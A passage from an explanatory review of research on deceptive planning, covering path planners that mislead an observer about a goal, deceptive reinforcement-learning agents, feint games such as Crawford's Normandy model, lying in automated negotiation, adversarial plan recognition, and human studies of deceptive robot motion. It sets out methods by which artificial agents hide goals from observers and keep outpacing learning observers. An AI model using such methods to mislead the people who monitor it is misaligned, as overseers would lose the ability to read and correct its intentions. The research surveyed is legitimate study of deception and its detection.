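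The 100% in the last row was guaranteed, because the program had removed every step that would have failed the test. The experiment's contribution is to show the downside of removing those steps. The experiment also tested the paths against an observer who reasons as their planner assumes, which is the most favourable case.

Even the shortest paths were mostly deceptive near the start, although an agent taking the shortest path isn't trying to mislead anyone. Shortest routes to different places often begin along the same road, so a deceptive step doesn't prove that the agent is pretending to follow another plan.

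The path through the decoy has a weakness that the results don't show. Masters and Sardina note that a person who watched the traveller reach the decoy and carry on would realise at once that the decoy was not her destination. The formula doesn't account for this because it leaves out how she got to her present position.

Xu and colleagues object that the last deceptive point is too narrow a measure, and that planning around it can sometimes make a path less deceptive. They also want to set a limit on distance. Their method gives every location a deception value, based on all the goals, and searches for the path with the highest total within the limit. A user can choose values that reward showing a false goal, hiding the real one, or a mixture of the two.

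On an 11 by 11 grid, with the limit set to the cost of the three lower-cost routes above, the paths for showing and for the mixture were deceptive at every checkpoint. The path for hiding looped at the beginning and was no longer deceptive in its last two-fifths. Presumably it looped because all goals are equally probable near the start, so circling there earns a high score for hiding at little path cost. Which measure suits Moira depends on how quickly Duncan can respond. If he can launch a boat in minutes, she needs him to be wrong until late in her trip, and an hour of confusion outside the harbour won't help her. Results from one small grid can't settle the matter in general. The method is also slow, because its running time grows exponentially with the size of the map, and most of the paper is about speeding it up by planning on a reduced copy of the map first.

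### Plans that are not journeys

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) considers planning tasks in general, not just travel, with an observer who sees only part of what happens. Each action produces an observation, but several actions may produce the same one. The observer therefore keeps a set of all the situations that fit the observations so far. A plan is "k-ambiguous" if, at the end, this set includes situations that satisfy at least *k* of the possible goals.

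In one example, an agent has to put block A on block B, and the observer's sensors reveal what kind of move it makes but not which block it moves. The shortest plan takes six actions. The ambiguous plan begins with the same six, which complete the task, and then adds six more in which the agent moves blocks C and D so that the observations would also fit two other goals. Kulkarni and colleagues call such actions "time-wasting".

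In another example, a robot cook wants to hide that it is adding sugar. It asks the person watching to stir, and while she is distracted it picks up an unlabelled container, so she knows only that it has added some ingredient. The method can also hide the next step from an observer who already knows the goal, by finding a plan whose observations fit several sufficiently different ways of reaching that goal.

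In the blocks task, the ambiguous plans produced an average of 9.3 observations per test problem, compared with 6.9 for plans designed to make the goal clear. The averages were 7.8 and 5.3 in a storage task, and nearly equal in a task with a robot gripper. Plans that make a goal clear can also include extra actions, so these averages don't measure how much extra effort hiding a goal takes compared with simply achieving it.

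In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, Price, Pereira and colleagues (2023) argue that ambiguity is not deception, because an observer who correctly believes that the real goal is one of three possibilities hasn't been deceived. They count an action as truthful if it could be the next step of a best plan for the real goal from the current situation, even if it would serve other goals equally well. By this standard, a shortest path to the real goal contains no deceptive actions, so honest travellers don't count as deceivers.

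Several of their methods use landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. To open a certain door, for example, an agent must have the key. One method finds the false goal that shares the most landmarks with the real one. The agent first achieves the shared landmarks, then those that only the false goal needs, and finally those that only the real goal needs. The shared landmarks correspond to what Bruce calls common steps, and they reveal least when they come first.

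Price and colleagues score a plan by dividing the fraction of its actions that are deceptive by the fraction of its cost that is extra. In their illustration, the best plan takes 24 actions. A plan of 48 actions, 14 of them deceptive, scores 0.58, and a plan of 30 actions, 4 of them deceptive, scores 0.67. When all actions have the same cost, the plan's length cancels out, so the score is the number of deceptive actions divided by the number of extra ones. On a plain grid, where each step off the best route has to be made up by another step, every deceptive plan scores one half. Because the score measures deception relative to extra cost rather than in total, a planner that simply maximised it might deceive very little.

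They therefore also tested the plans on two goal-recognition programs, using ten problems in each of three tasks. The table gives the results for one program, Mirroring, on plans that head for a decoy before turning to the real goal.

| Task | Cost of best plan | Cost with decoy | Part of best plan during which the real goal was not ranked first | Same, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on a grid with keys and locks | 6.8 | 14.0 | 72% | 92% |
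| Stacking blocks | 8.0 | 17.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Delivering packages | 13.7 | 21.3 | 44% | 90% |

In the package task, a lower-cost method gave a useful compromise. The agent first went to a state roughly between the real goal and the goal nearest to the start. This raised the average plan cost to 16, and for 69% of the plan Mirroring did not rank the real goal first. Generally, higher-cost plans were more deceptive.

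The results depended heavily on which program acted as the observer. Mirroring failed to rank the real goal first for 72% of the honest plans on the grid. The other program, which also uses landmarks, failed for only 31% of the honest plans but 83% of those with the decoy. The decoy seems to add little against Mirroring, which already fails on most honest plans.

### Uncertain journeys and learned behaviour

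All these planners assume that each action has a known result. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) covers actions with several possible results, such as a drive that takes ten or twenty minutes depending on traffic. The observer again judges the agent by its starting and current states. The agent minimises one of two penalties, summed over the states it expects to visit, while keeping the highest possible chance of reaching its real goal.

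- For exaggeration, which means behaving as though heading for a decoy, the penalty is 1 + P(real goal) − P(most probable decoy).
- For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals.

Moira's exaggeration penalty would be about 0.04 at Seal Island, 1 at the point where the islands tie, and 1.76 halfway along the direct route. The ambiguity penalty reverses the order of the first two, because it is zero at the tie and nearly the highest possible at Seal Island. Moira could keep the islands exactly tied from the harbour to the turning point by following a gentle curve, which would make her whole trip about 12.3 miles.

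A longer route passes through more states and usually adds up more penalties, so the agent may not go all the way to a distant decoy. Savas and colleagues include a setting that shrinks the penalties far from the start. When they lowered this setting in one example, the agent went to the decoy first, as in Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy.

They also vary how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. If the observer expects perfect efficiency, the agent can mislead it with a small deviation. As the observer expects less efficiency, the agent has to go closer to the decoy to mislead it. If the observer expects the agent to wander at random, no route will mislead it, so the agent takes the shortest one. For example, if Duncan thinks Moira is a hopeless navigator, he won't infer her destination from her route, so she sails straight to Gull Island.

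Savas and colleagues applied the method to the streets of Manhattan, using real traffic speeds. They required the agent to have at least an 80% chance of arriving on time. The agent drove directly to its goal when the limit was 30 minutes, but with 40 minutes it first crossed to the other side of the road network, towards the decoy. They also tested exaggerated routes on people.

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) starts from agents that have learned by trial and error how valuable each action is for each possible goal. Unlike all the planners above, such an agent needs no model of how its actions change the world. The paper gives the agent two ways to hide its goal. In the ambiguity model, it chooses actions that make progress towards the real goal while keeping the possible goals as equally probable as it can. It disregards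 goals that have become implausible, because otherwise it would zigzag between all the goals. In the irrationality model, it balances progress towards the real goal with behaviour that makes little sense for any goal.

The researchers used a naive observer program to estimate how probable each goal looked, then measured the gap between the most probable false goal and the real one, averaged along each path. An honest agent scored −0.24. The ambiguity model scored −0.16, and the irrationality model scored −0.13 at a mild setting and −0.009 at a stronger one. The improvements over honesty were statistically significant, but even the best score is slightly negative, so on average the observer still rated the real goal a little more likely than any false one. This isn't surprising, because the agents are designed only to hide their goals, not to make a false one look more likely. The strongest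 irrational agents sometimes took paths more than four times as long as the honest one, which suggests that erratic behaviour is an inefficient way to hide a goal.

A learned method can also avoid replanning for each new map. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes agents that remain deceptive on maps they weren't trained on. Users can adjust how deceptive the agents are.

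### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer work still uses the two penalties. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) applies them where the observer can interfere with the agent's journey. It notes that an agent which only minimised the exaggeration penalty would be completely deceptive, so the planner has to require it to reach the real goal eventually. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) points out a similar problem with hiding. An agent whose only task is to hide its goal may do nothing, just as Moira could keep her secret perfectly by never leaving the harbour.

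*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with several observers who each see part of the map. The agent wants to inform some of them and mislead others. Moira might have a sister on the coast who should know where she is going. In one simulation, the agent reveals as much as it can while a friendly observer sees it, and crosses an unfriendly observer's area so briefly that his conclusion doesn't change.

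The case is harder when the possible goals lie in opposite directions. The agent sets off towards the decoy, and for several steps in the middle of its path the observer is nearly 100% confident that the decoy is the real goal. The observer doesn't identify the right goal until almost the thirtieth step. The paper recommends a decoy for such situations, but Masters and Sardina's formula suggests a drawback. If the goals lie in exactly opposite directions, *c* equals *a* + *b*, so the last deceptive point can be no closer to the real goal than the start. The agent deceives the observer for a long time, but then has to travel the whole distance to its goal without deceiving the observer. That could still be worthwhile if the observer has gone to the decoy and can't get back.

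In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), one or more agents plan a short stretch at a time and then replan, so they can adapt on the way. During the journey, a user can also change how the agents deceive. The observer is passive and expects the agents to follow the best path, whereas the observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) learns from repeated encounters.

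### What a decoy goal leaves out

Unlike Bruce's diagrams, these planners can find a deceptive course of action by themselves and calculate its cost. But they do this by reducing the pretended plan to very little. Moira's planner represents the whole pretended plan as "Seal Island" with a probability attached, whereas the fox wanted the rooster to believe in an invitation, a walk, a meal and a friendly host.

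A goal without a plan can't explain someone's actions. If Moira were really going to fish off Seal Island, she would stop there and haul her pots. She might also leave at a different time to catch the tide, and carry shorter ropes if the water was shallower. Duncan could notice any of this from the quay, but a planner that represents only positions can't account for it. Planners for general tasks could include the ropes and pots as actions and facts. Even then, they would still model the observer as only ranking the agent's possible goals, with no beliefs about what the agent knows or why it wants the goal.

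The modeller also has to supply the list of goals, and the observer can only choose from it. Duncan can't conclude that Moira is out for a sail, that her engine has failed, or that she is heading for an island he has never heard of. In a belief space, by contrast, a character may lack an idea altogether, which is how the fox overlooks the dog.

The planner also leaves out what Moira wants Duncan to do. Benke and colleagues criticised this kind of deception for being an end in itself, and the last deceptive point illustrates their complaint. Whether four miles in plain sight is too many depends on how fast Duncan's boat is and where he has sent it, but the formula includes neither. A modeller could combine the approaches by working out what Duncan has to believe, and until when, and then searching for the shortest route that keeps him believing it.

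Most of these planners also assume that the observer doesn't expect deception. Masters and Sardina call their observer naive in this sense, and they consider the assumption reasonable for a first or only encounter. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* makes the same assumption when it calculates what an observer will believe about a hidden goal. Moira has a belief about what Duncan thinks her goal is, but Duncan has no belief about what she wants him to think. Even if he watched her sail past Seal Island every morning for a month, under the formula he would still expect her to stop there each time.

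## Allowing for a party that expects deception

If Duncan suspects that Moira knows he is watching, he can infer much less from her course towards Seal Island. She would steer that way if she were going there, but also if she only wanted him to think she was. Moira can work this out too. Once each allows for the other's reasoning, it is hard to see why anyone would bother to pretend, or why a pretence would succeed.

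Yet people do pretend to enemies who expect it. To convince the Germans that the invasion would come at Calais, the Allied planners of Operation Fortitude invented an army group in south-east England, gave it dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and had double agents report on it. The German command knew that an invader would try to mislead it, but still kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings began.

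Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from this case. He wanted to explain how an announced intention can mislead an enemy, and why the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy rather than the reverse.

### Why an announcement should tell the defender nothing

In slides with the same title, Crawford (2001) reduces the invasion to a small game. The attacker lands at Calais or Normandy, and the defender can guard only one of them. An undefended landing at Normandy is worth 1 to the attacker, and one at Calais is worth more, say 2, because it is easier. A landing at a guarded place is worth nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

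| | Defender guards Calais | Defender guards Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker lands at Calais | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker lands at Normandy | 1 | 0 |

Each side has to be unpredictable. If the attacker always chose Calais, the defender would always guard it, and the attacker would then do better at Normandy. The game reaches an equilibrium only when each side chooses at random, with probabilities the other side cannot exploit.

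The attacker should choose Calais with probability 1/3. A defender who guards Calais then loses 1 with probability 2/3, and one who guards Normandy loses 2 with probability 1/3, so the average loss is 2/3 either way. The defender should guard Calais with probability 2/3. An attacker who lands at Calais then wins 2 with probability 1/3, and one who lands at Normandy wins 1 with probability 2/3, so the average gain is 2/3 either way. The attacker lands less often at Calais, the better place, because the defender is more likely to be there.

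Suppose the attacker first announces a destination, but can name either place without penalty and then attack the other. If the defender were more likely to guard Calais after hearing "Calais" than after hearing "Normandy", attackers would always name the place they weren't going to attack. A defender who realised this would guard the place that wasn't named, and attackers would respond by telling the truth. This cycle stops only when the defender ignores the announcement and guards Calais with probability 2/3. The announcement then deceives nobody, and the attack is still worth 2/3.

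The argument depends on the two sides having exactly opposed interests. Sam would be foolish to ignore what Ruth tells him about her plans, because she usually has no reason to mislead him. An enemy who can pass for a friend may benefit from the same trust. Crawford mentions a 1985 analysis by the economist Joel Sobel, in which an enemy builds a reputation as a friend over repeated dealings and eventually exploits it.

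Another way round the argument is to assume that pretending uses force the attacker could have put into the real attack. In Hendricks and McAfee's analysis of Fortitude, which Crawford also summarises, the attacker divides a fixed force between the two places. The defender sees an unreliable sign of where that force is, then divides his own.

If the sign is poor, the attacker puts most of his force in one place, chosen at random, and the defender sends everything to the place that seems more likely. If the sign is better, the attacker varies his preparations enough that the defender learns nothing from the sign, so he sometimes attacks where he has put less of his force. Better reconnaissance hurts the attacker in the first situation but helps him in the second.

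Crawford objects that dummy craft and radio messages cost very little compared with an invasion force, so the Allied pretence was closer to cheap talk. He also objects that Hendricks and McAfee treat the two places as interchangeable, which leaves the direction of the feint to chance. And he doubts that opponents who meet only once would settle on such a delicate balance of probabilities.

### Why the feint was at Calais

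Crawford's own explanation still assumes that the announcement itself doesn't affect either side's payoff, but drops the assumption that everybody reasons perfectly. The simplest attacker tells the truth. An attacker who thinks one step further expects the defender to believe him, so he lies. One who thinks another step expects the defender to see through a lie, so he tells the truth, and so on. Each of these attackers is therefore either a truth-teller or a liar. The corresponding defenders are "believers", who guard the place the attacker names, and "inverters", who guard the other one.

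In the model, truth-tellers announce Calais and liars announce Normandy, but both land at Calais, because an attacker who expects his message to work wants the bigger prize.

Crawford adds "sophisticated" players on both sides. They can't tell what type of opponent they face, but they know how common each type is and choose the best response to the mixture. Suppose that 50% of attackers are liars, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated. Among defenders, 30% are believers, 10% are inverters and 60% are sophisticated. (These proportions are invented for illustration.)

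A sophisticated defender guards Calais whatever he hears. If he hears "Normandy", he expects a landing at Calais, because only liars in this population announce Normandy. If he hears "Calais", the attacker is either a truth-teller, who will land there, or a sophisticated attacker, who may land at Normandy. Truth-tellers make up 60% of the attackers who announce Calais. Even if all the others land at Normandy, he loses 0.4 on average by guarding Calais (a loss of 1 with probability 40%), but would lose 1.2 by guarding Normandy (a loss of 2 with probability 60%).

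The sophisticated attacker can predict this, and has four options:

| He announces | He lands at | Defenders guarding the wrong place | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated defenders (90%) | 0.9 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated defenders (70%) | 0.7 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers (30%) | 0.6 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters (10%) | 0.2 |

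The best option is to feint at Calais and land at Normandy, as the Allies did. The reverse feint would win twice as much against each believer, but nothing against the sophisticated defenders, who are guarding Calais anyway. With Calais worth 2, the feint at Calais is better when sophisticated defenders outnumber believers and believers outnumber inverters.

The sophisticated defender in this example guards the wrong place against a sophisticated attacker, but he hasn't been deceived. He knows that the announcement may be a feint and accepts the smaller loss to avoid the larger one. The attacker couldn't tell him from a defender who believed the announcement by watching where he sends his troops. He also isn't practising double deception like the rooster's, because he isn't trying to appear fooled.

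The pretence adds only 0.2 to the value of landing at Normandy, the difference between the first two rows of the table. Most of the attacker's advantage comes from defenders who would have been at Calais even without the pretence. This suggests caution in judging real deceptions by their results, because an enemy may have had his own reasons for doing what the deceiver wanted.

The feint also depends on sophisticated attackers being fairly rare. Suppose 60% of attackers are sophisticated and only 10% are truth-tellers. If sophisticated attackers used the usual feint, someone who announced Calais would be six times as likely to be sophisticated as truthful. A sophisticated defender would therefore guard Normandy, and the attacker could no longer rely on the feint. Both sophisticated players would have to choose at random again. With the same mixture of defenders as before, the attack would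 be worth 2/3 on average to every type of attacker, because these random choices would cancel out what each sophisticated player could gain by fooling the simpler ones.

Crawford suspects that populations tend to move towards this state. As long as sophisticated players do better than the others, more people will become sophisticated, until all types do equally well. Simpler players can then survive indefinitely alongside sophisticated ones.

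Crawford's example sets the value of Calais at 1.4, with three believers to every inverter and three liars to every truth-teller. The Fortitude pattern then requires believers to make up less than 58% of defenders and sophisticated players less than 26% of attackers. He calls these ranges plausible but doesn't estimate the proportions from data. In the model, the Allied choice makes sense under fairly undemanding conditions. One invasion isn't enough evidence that those conditions held in 1944, and with more believers in the population, the opposite feint would look just as sensible.

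The model also assumes that both sides know how common each type is. Crawford argues that people could learn this from many roughly similar conflicts. That seems more realistic than expecting them to work out a delicate balance of probabilities for a unique event, though a general can't be sure his opponent belongs to the usual population.

### Claims that can be checked

A planner also has to consider what happens if the target sees through the deception. Davis's survey *Deception in Game Theory* (2016) found few studies that explicitly considered the cost of a deception, and none that addressed the risk that an opponent aware of it would counter it. Crawford's sophisticated attacker already faces opponents who expect lies, so Davis seems to mean a risk that the planner measures in advance.

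Davis proposes such a measure for deceptions that change how the target sees a game's payoffs. He tested it on a simulated air battle in which each side has seven options, so there are 49 outcomes and 98 payoffs. His program found seven efficient deceptions, but each required misleading the target about at least 94 of the payoffs at once, which few deceivers could do.

Many of the deceptions carried no risk by this measure. A deception has zero risk if the target could do nothing useful after discovering it, or if he could discover it only by choosing an option that looks worse to him. But a suspicious target might choose that option if he thinks one apparently bad move is worth making to test what he has been led to believe.

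Claims about plans can often be tested, although Crawford's defender can't test an announcement before the landing. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) study programs with different owners that bargain over who will do which jobs. Each program acts in its own interest, so it may declare a job it doesn't have, which amounts to pretending that it plans to do that job.

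In a standard example, two postmen, here called Alf and Bea, each have letters for a farm three miles west of the post office and a cottage one mile east of it. Making both deliveries and returning means walking eight miles. If they share the work, one walks six miles and the other two, so they toss a coin for the cottage and each walks four miles on average.

Alf can improve his chances by claiming that he also has a letter for a mill five miles east. His round would then be sixteen miles if he did it alone. Bea won't agree to take the eastern side, because that would mean walking ten miles, more than her original eight, so she takes the farm and Alf goes east. He delivers the letter to the cottage and comes home, having walked two miles.

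If there is no letter for the mill, delivering it is a phantom task, and Bea can expose the lie by asking to see the letter. But Alf could scribble a note to the miller and hand it over. The delivery would then be a decoy task, one that the liar can produce on demand, and seeing the letter wouldn't help her. The dummy landing craft in Operation Fortitude worked in a similar way, since reconnaissance aircraft could photograph them but they couldn't have carried anyone across the Channel.

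Inspecting the letter and checking its delivery are different tests. If Bea makes sure that the miller gets his note, Alf has to walk ten miles instead of two. A closer address wouldn't help him either. Suppose the two choose the division that maximizes the product of the distances it saves them, as is common in this work. Alf then has to name a place more than three miles away to be sure of the eastern side, so delivering the decoy would take more than six miles, and he would have done better to toss the coin. On this road, a decoy helps Alf only if he can throw it away once they have agreed.

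The two postmen could also share the work differently. Under an "all-or-nothing" deal, one of them delivers everything, and a weighted coin decides which. The weighting again maximises the product of their expected savings. If both are honest, the coin is fair, and each has a 50% chance of walking eight miles. Suppose Alf declares the letter for the mill, which makes the combined round appear to be sixteen miles. Let *p* be the probability that he has to walk it.

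1. Alf's round alone would apparently be 16 miles, so his expected saving is 16 − 16*p*.
2. Bea's would be 8 miles, so hers is 8 − 16(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 8.
3. The two savings always add up to 8, so their product is largest when they are equal, at *p* = 3/4.

Alf now has a 75% chance of doing the whole round. Even if he skips the mill, he walks six miles on average, compared with four if he had been honest. By exaggerating his workload, he has made the agreement look more valuable to him, so he has to take a larger share of the work.

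Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove more generally that, with all-or-nothing deals, lying never benefits an agent in "concave" domains, where having other jobs never increases the work that a new job adds. The road is an example, because a postman who already has to go four miles east can deliver to the cottage on the way. In the wider class of "subadditive" domains, where doing two sets of jobs together never takes more work than doing them separately, decoy lies often do benefit the liar. The liar doesn't need to know all of the other agent's jobs.

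A designer who can choose the rules may therefore be able to make some pretences pointless without having to detect them. This helps with postmen, who both gain from an agreement and might accept such rules beforehand, but not with an invader and a defender, who have no agreement to reach.

### Observers who reason about the deceiver

The naive observer judges Moira's route as if she didn't know anyone was watching. Some earlier programs for adversarial plan recognition allowed for actions the observer failed to see, but treated the gaps as accidental. *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, 2012) instead models a contest between an observer and an "actor" who chooses actions partly because they are hard to detect.

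At each step the actor takes an action and the observer chooses a sensor. The sensor gives an unreliable reading of the action, and some sensors detect particular actions better than others. The actor sees neither the observer's choices nor the readings. When the actor has finished, its payoff is the value of the plan divided by one plus the number of actions that the observer identified correctly. For example, a plan with a value of 9 gives a payoff of 3 if the observer identifies two of its actions, and a plan with a value of 7 gives a payoff of 3.5 if the observer identifies one. The actor may therefore prefer a less valuable plan that is easier to hide.

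Each side looks for a strategy that the other can't exploit, which usually involves some randomness. If two actions are about equally useful and different sensors detect them, the actor should vary which one it takes. The observer then uses the sensor readings and its knowledge of the actor's strategy to work out which plan the actor is most likely following.

Lisý and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with three plans, A, B and C, worth an expected 9, 9 and 7 to the actor. Based on the readings, the probabilities appear to be 20%, 30% and 50%. An ordinary recognition program picks C. So does a program that multiplies each plan's probability by its value, which gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.5. But a rational actor would never choose C, because A and B are both worth more, so the game-theoretic observer rules it out and picks B.

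That conclusion depends on the assumption that the actor is rational and values the plans as the observer thinks. Crawford's truth-tellers and liars would violate that assumption. If even a few actors choose C, by mistake or for their own reasons, an observer that assigns C zero probability will miss all of them, however clear the readings are.

The model also barely represents pretended plans. The actor's payoff depends on how many of its actions the observer identifies, not on what the observer believes about the whole plan. An actor gains from a misread action whether the observer assigns it to another plan or fails to connect it to any plan. The model is therefore better at explaining how to hide from a suspicious observer than how to mislead one.

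Solving the game exactly is rarely practical. A ten-step game in which each side has five choices at every step has more than 10²⁰ positions. Lisý and colleagues reduce this by keeping a separate record of what each side can know. The actor's record then has fewer than 10⁷ positions and the observer's fewer than 10¹⁴. They still have to approximate the solution by playing out sample games. In tests on an artificial problem based on network security, their method did significantly better than several simple alternatives.

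*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) lets the observer act on its guess. An attacker moves through a network towards a secret target, and at every step the defender chooses one possible target to protect. Each step reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount, and by a further amount if the defender is protecting the right target. The attacker receives a reward on arrival. It wants a short route, but a route that reveals the target early gives the defender more time to protect it.

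Suppose there are three possible targets, each step costs the attacker 1, and each step during which the defender protects the right target costs another 3. A direct route takes four steps and reveals the target after the first. If the defender guesses at random until then, the first step costs 2 on average and the other three cost 4 each, for a total of 14. A six-step route that reveals nothing until the end costs an average of 2 per step, or 12 in total, so the detour is better. If protection added only 1 per step, the direct route would be better, at about 7.3 against 8 for the detour. Counting these costs addresses a weakness of measuring only how long an observer stays deceived, because it makes the value of deception depend on what the observer would otherwise do.

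To keep the calculation manageable, Ang and colleagues restrict both sides to strategies that depend only on the attacker's current position and, for the attacker, its target. The defender therefore can't take into account how the attacker got there, such as whether it just walked past a decoy. They argue that the position reveals much of the attacker's intention, but it was an open question whether such strategies can be optimal in this game.

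They also let the defender block some routes before the game begins. Computing the best choice of blocks takes a long time, but a faster approximate method came close to it in their experiments.

### Observers who learn

Game-theoretic observers expect deception from the start, but they need to know the possible plans and what each is worth to the other side. An observer who has seen many earlier journeys may not need to reason about motives. If Moira passes Seal Island every morning on her way to Gull, and Duncan keeps a log of her trips, he will learn that a boat steering for Seal ends up at Gull. This makes him something like one of Crawford's inverters.

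*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tests deceptive routes under these conditions. The maps are grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, with large obstacles and five possible goals. The observer is a neural network that the researchers first train on honest journeys. On each trip it sees the first 40% to 60% of the route and estimates how probable each goal is. Afterwards it receives the complete route and the real goal, and adjusts itself. The agent receives the observer's predictions. The researchers ran each 400-trip test 100 times, with different random starting conditions.

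The ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues, which keeps several goals plausible, works well at first because the observer has seen only efficient, honest journeys, and no honest traveller would take the model's route. But the route hardly changes from trip to trip, and such an unusual route is easy to recognise. The observer comes to associate it with the real goal, and by the last trip identifies the goal early in the journey.

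If the agent adjusts its route after every trip, using the observer's last prediction, its deception also becomes less effective over the 400 trips. This is because the agent is always responding to the observer as it was on the previous trip, and the observer has learned from that trip too. The paper calls this "adaptation lag" and proposes a method called Deceptive Meta Planning to address it.

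The new method also adjusts the agent's route after each trip. Part of the agent's reward for reaching the goal shrinks as the observer becomes more confident of that goal, so if the observer gives the real goal a probability of 80%, the agent keeps only a fifth of that part. The agent also earns a reward for leaving the observer equally unsure about all the goals. After every two trips, the method uses the changes in the observer to revise the settings from which the agent begins its next adjustments. This is meant to help the agent adapt quickly to whatever the observer learns next.

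Throughout the 400 trips, this agent kept the observer's estimate for the real goal lower than any other method did. Its routes became more varied and somewhat longer over time. Revising the starting settings after every trip instead of every two mostly removed the advantage over simple adjustment, and waiting too long between revisions made the results slightly worse.

In a second experiment, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most probable. The researchers took agents and observers that had already met 50, 200 or 400 times and ran 100 trials for each combination. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was much slower for agents using the new method than for the others.

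These conditions favour the deceiver because, after every trip, the agent finds out exactly how probable the observer thought each goal was. Duncan, by contrast, won't tell Moira what he guessed. She could infer a little from where he took his boat, but he might have gone there for other reasons, or to mislead her. The observer in the experiment learns from past routes, but it doesn't try to mislead the agent or work out what the agent will try next.

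Varying the route can't protect a destination that never changes. If Moira fishes off Gull Island every day and Duncan eventually finds out, he can go there without watching her. To keep him uncertain, she would have to fish off Seal Island on some days, and on those days her plan to fish there would be real.

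## Testing whether people believe the pretended plan

When a planner and its observer use the same formula, a route the planner rates as deceptive will deceive that observer, but only an experiment can show whether it would deceive Duncan.

Suppose Moira shows strangers a chart with both islands and a film of her boat's track, stops the film partway, and asks where the boat is going and how sure they are. The film should stop at different points for different viewers, because a route may fool everyone just outside the harbour but nobody by the end. Other viewers should see the direct route to Gull Island as a baseline. Some of them will guess wrong even without any pretence, so only errors beyond that number can be attributed to the pretence. Ideally each viewer sees one clip, since anyone who has watched the boat sail past Seal Island will be warier next time.

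Counting wrong answers doesn't separate people who were fooled from people who were unsure, because with two islands, viewers who guess at random will be wrong half the time. Asking viewers how confident they are helps, but researchers often combine the guess and the confidence rating into one score, making the rating positive if the guess was wrong and negative if it was right. If half the viewers are certain of Seal and half are certain of Gull, the average score is zero, the same as when everyone is guessing. Researchers need the individual ratings to tell these cases apart.

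### Discs, arms and bottles

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) ran seven studies of deceptive movement in *Deceptive robot motion*, which extends their conference paper *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014). They first asked six people and a professional animator to draw paths for a disc that had to hide which target it was heading for. In the six people's drawings for the main layouts, the disc made an exaggerated move towards a wrong target in 67% of cases, switched back and forth between targets in 14%, and kept the targets equally plausible in about 5%.

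The researchers then compared three deceptive paths with a straight line. The first was a typical drawing, in which the disc hovered around the wrong target before leaving it. The second was the animator's path. A program computed the third by making the real target look as improbable as possible along the way. The researchers recruited viewers through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each viewer watched one clip that stopped at one of three moments, chose between two targets and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 234 people, or about 20 per clip.

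All three deceptive paths produced significantly more wrong answers overall than the straight line. Near the end, however, 65% of viewers identified the real target from the computed path, and it was no longer significantly more deceptive than the straight line. The hovering path was the most deceptive at that stage.

A further 313 people saw computed paths that exaggerated, switched or stayed ambiguous. Exaggeration caused the most errors and switching the fewest. On the ambiguous path, about half the answers were right, much as the formula predicted. But a surprisingly large number of viewers were very confident that the disc was "clearly" going to one target, when it was moving straight between them. Observers may therefore feel sure of one target even when the formula rates both equally likely. If Moira keeps the two islands equally probable, Duncan may still set off confidently for Gull.

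Dragan and colleagues repeated the comparison with video of a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. The deceptive reach again caused significantly more errors among 120 viewers. Some who expected the arm to take the wrong bottle still believed this after the arm began to turn away, and explained the turn as an adjustment of the hand. A few others guessed correctly from the start because of false ideas about how the arm worked, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a viewer recognised the pretence.

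In the next experiment, 12 people played against the robot in person. They had to work out which bottle it was reaching for and take it before the robot did. The robot reached directly for each bottle once in two practice rounds, then made a deceptive reach. Seven players thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way. Someone can thus be wrong about the goal, learn the truth, and still not realise that there was a pretended plan, which would help a deceiver who wants to use the trick again.

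After the deception, the players trusted the robot less and rated it a better opponent. They also found it more engaging, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With so few players, the split between seven and five is weak evidence of how often people in general would recognise the intention.

### Seeing the trick six times

Dragan and colleagues' last study showed 51 people six rounds each. Midway through each round, viewers guessed the disc's target, then watched the rest and learned the answer. For one group, the disc always exaggerated its movement towards the wrong target, and for another it always moved ambiguously. For the third, it exaggerated in the first round, and after that it was equally likely to exaggerate or to show its real target clearly.

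In the first round, exaggeration fooled every viewer who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, viewers had become much better at predicting the disc that always exaggerated, and the ambiguous path caused significantly more errors than exaggeration did. Over all six rounds, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The mixed strategy caused the most errors overall. It follows from the same kind of reasoning as Crawford's invasion game. If the disc is honest half the time, at random, a viewer can do no better than guess. These viewers still mostly believed whatever the disc seemed to show. The random choices happened to produce four deceptive rounds and two honest ones, so someone who believed the disc every time would have been wrong four times out of six, compared with three for someone who guessed. The strategy's lead may therefore partly reflect chance.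 Dragan and colleagues expected its advantage over ambiguity to disappear in a much longer series.

### Do people infer goals as the programs do?

Savas and colleagues tested their planner's exaggerated routes on people in two experiments. The first used a small grid with obstacles and two possible goals. Each of the 320 participants saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of one route, guessed the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

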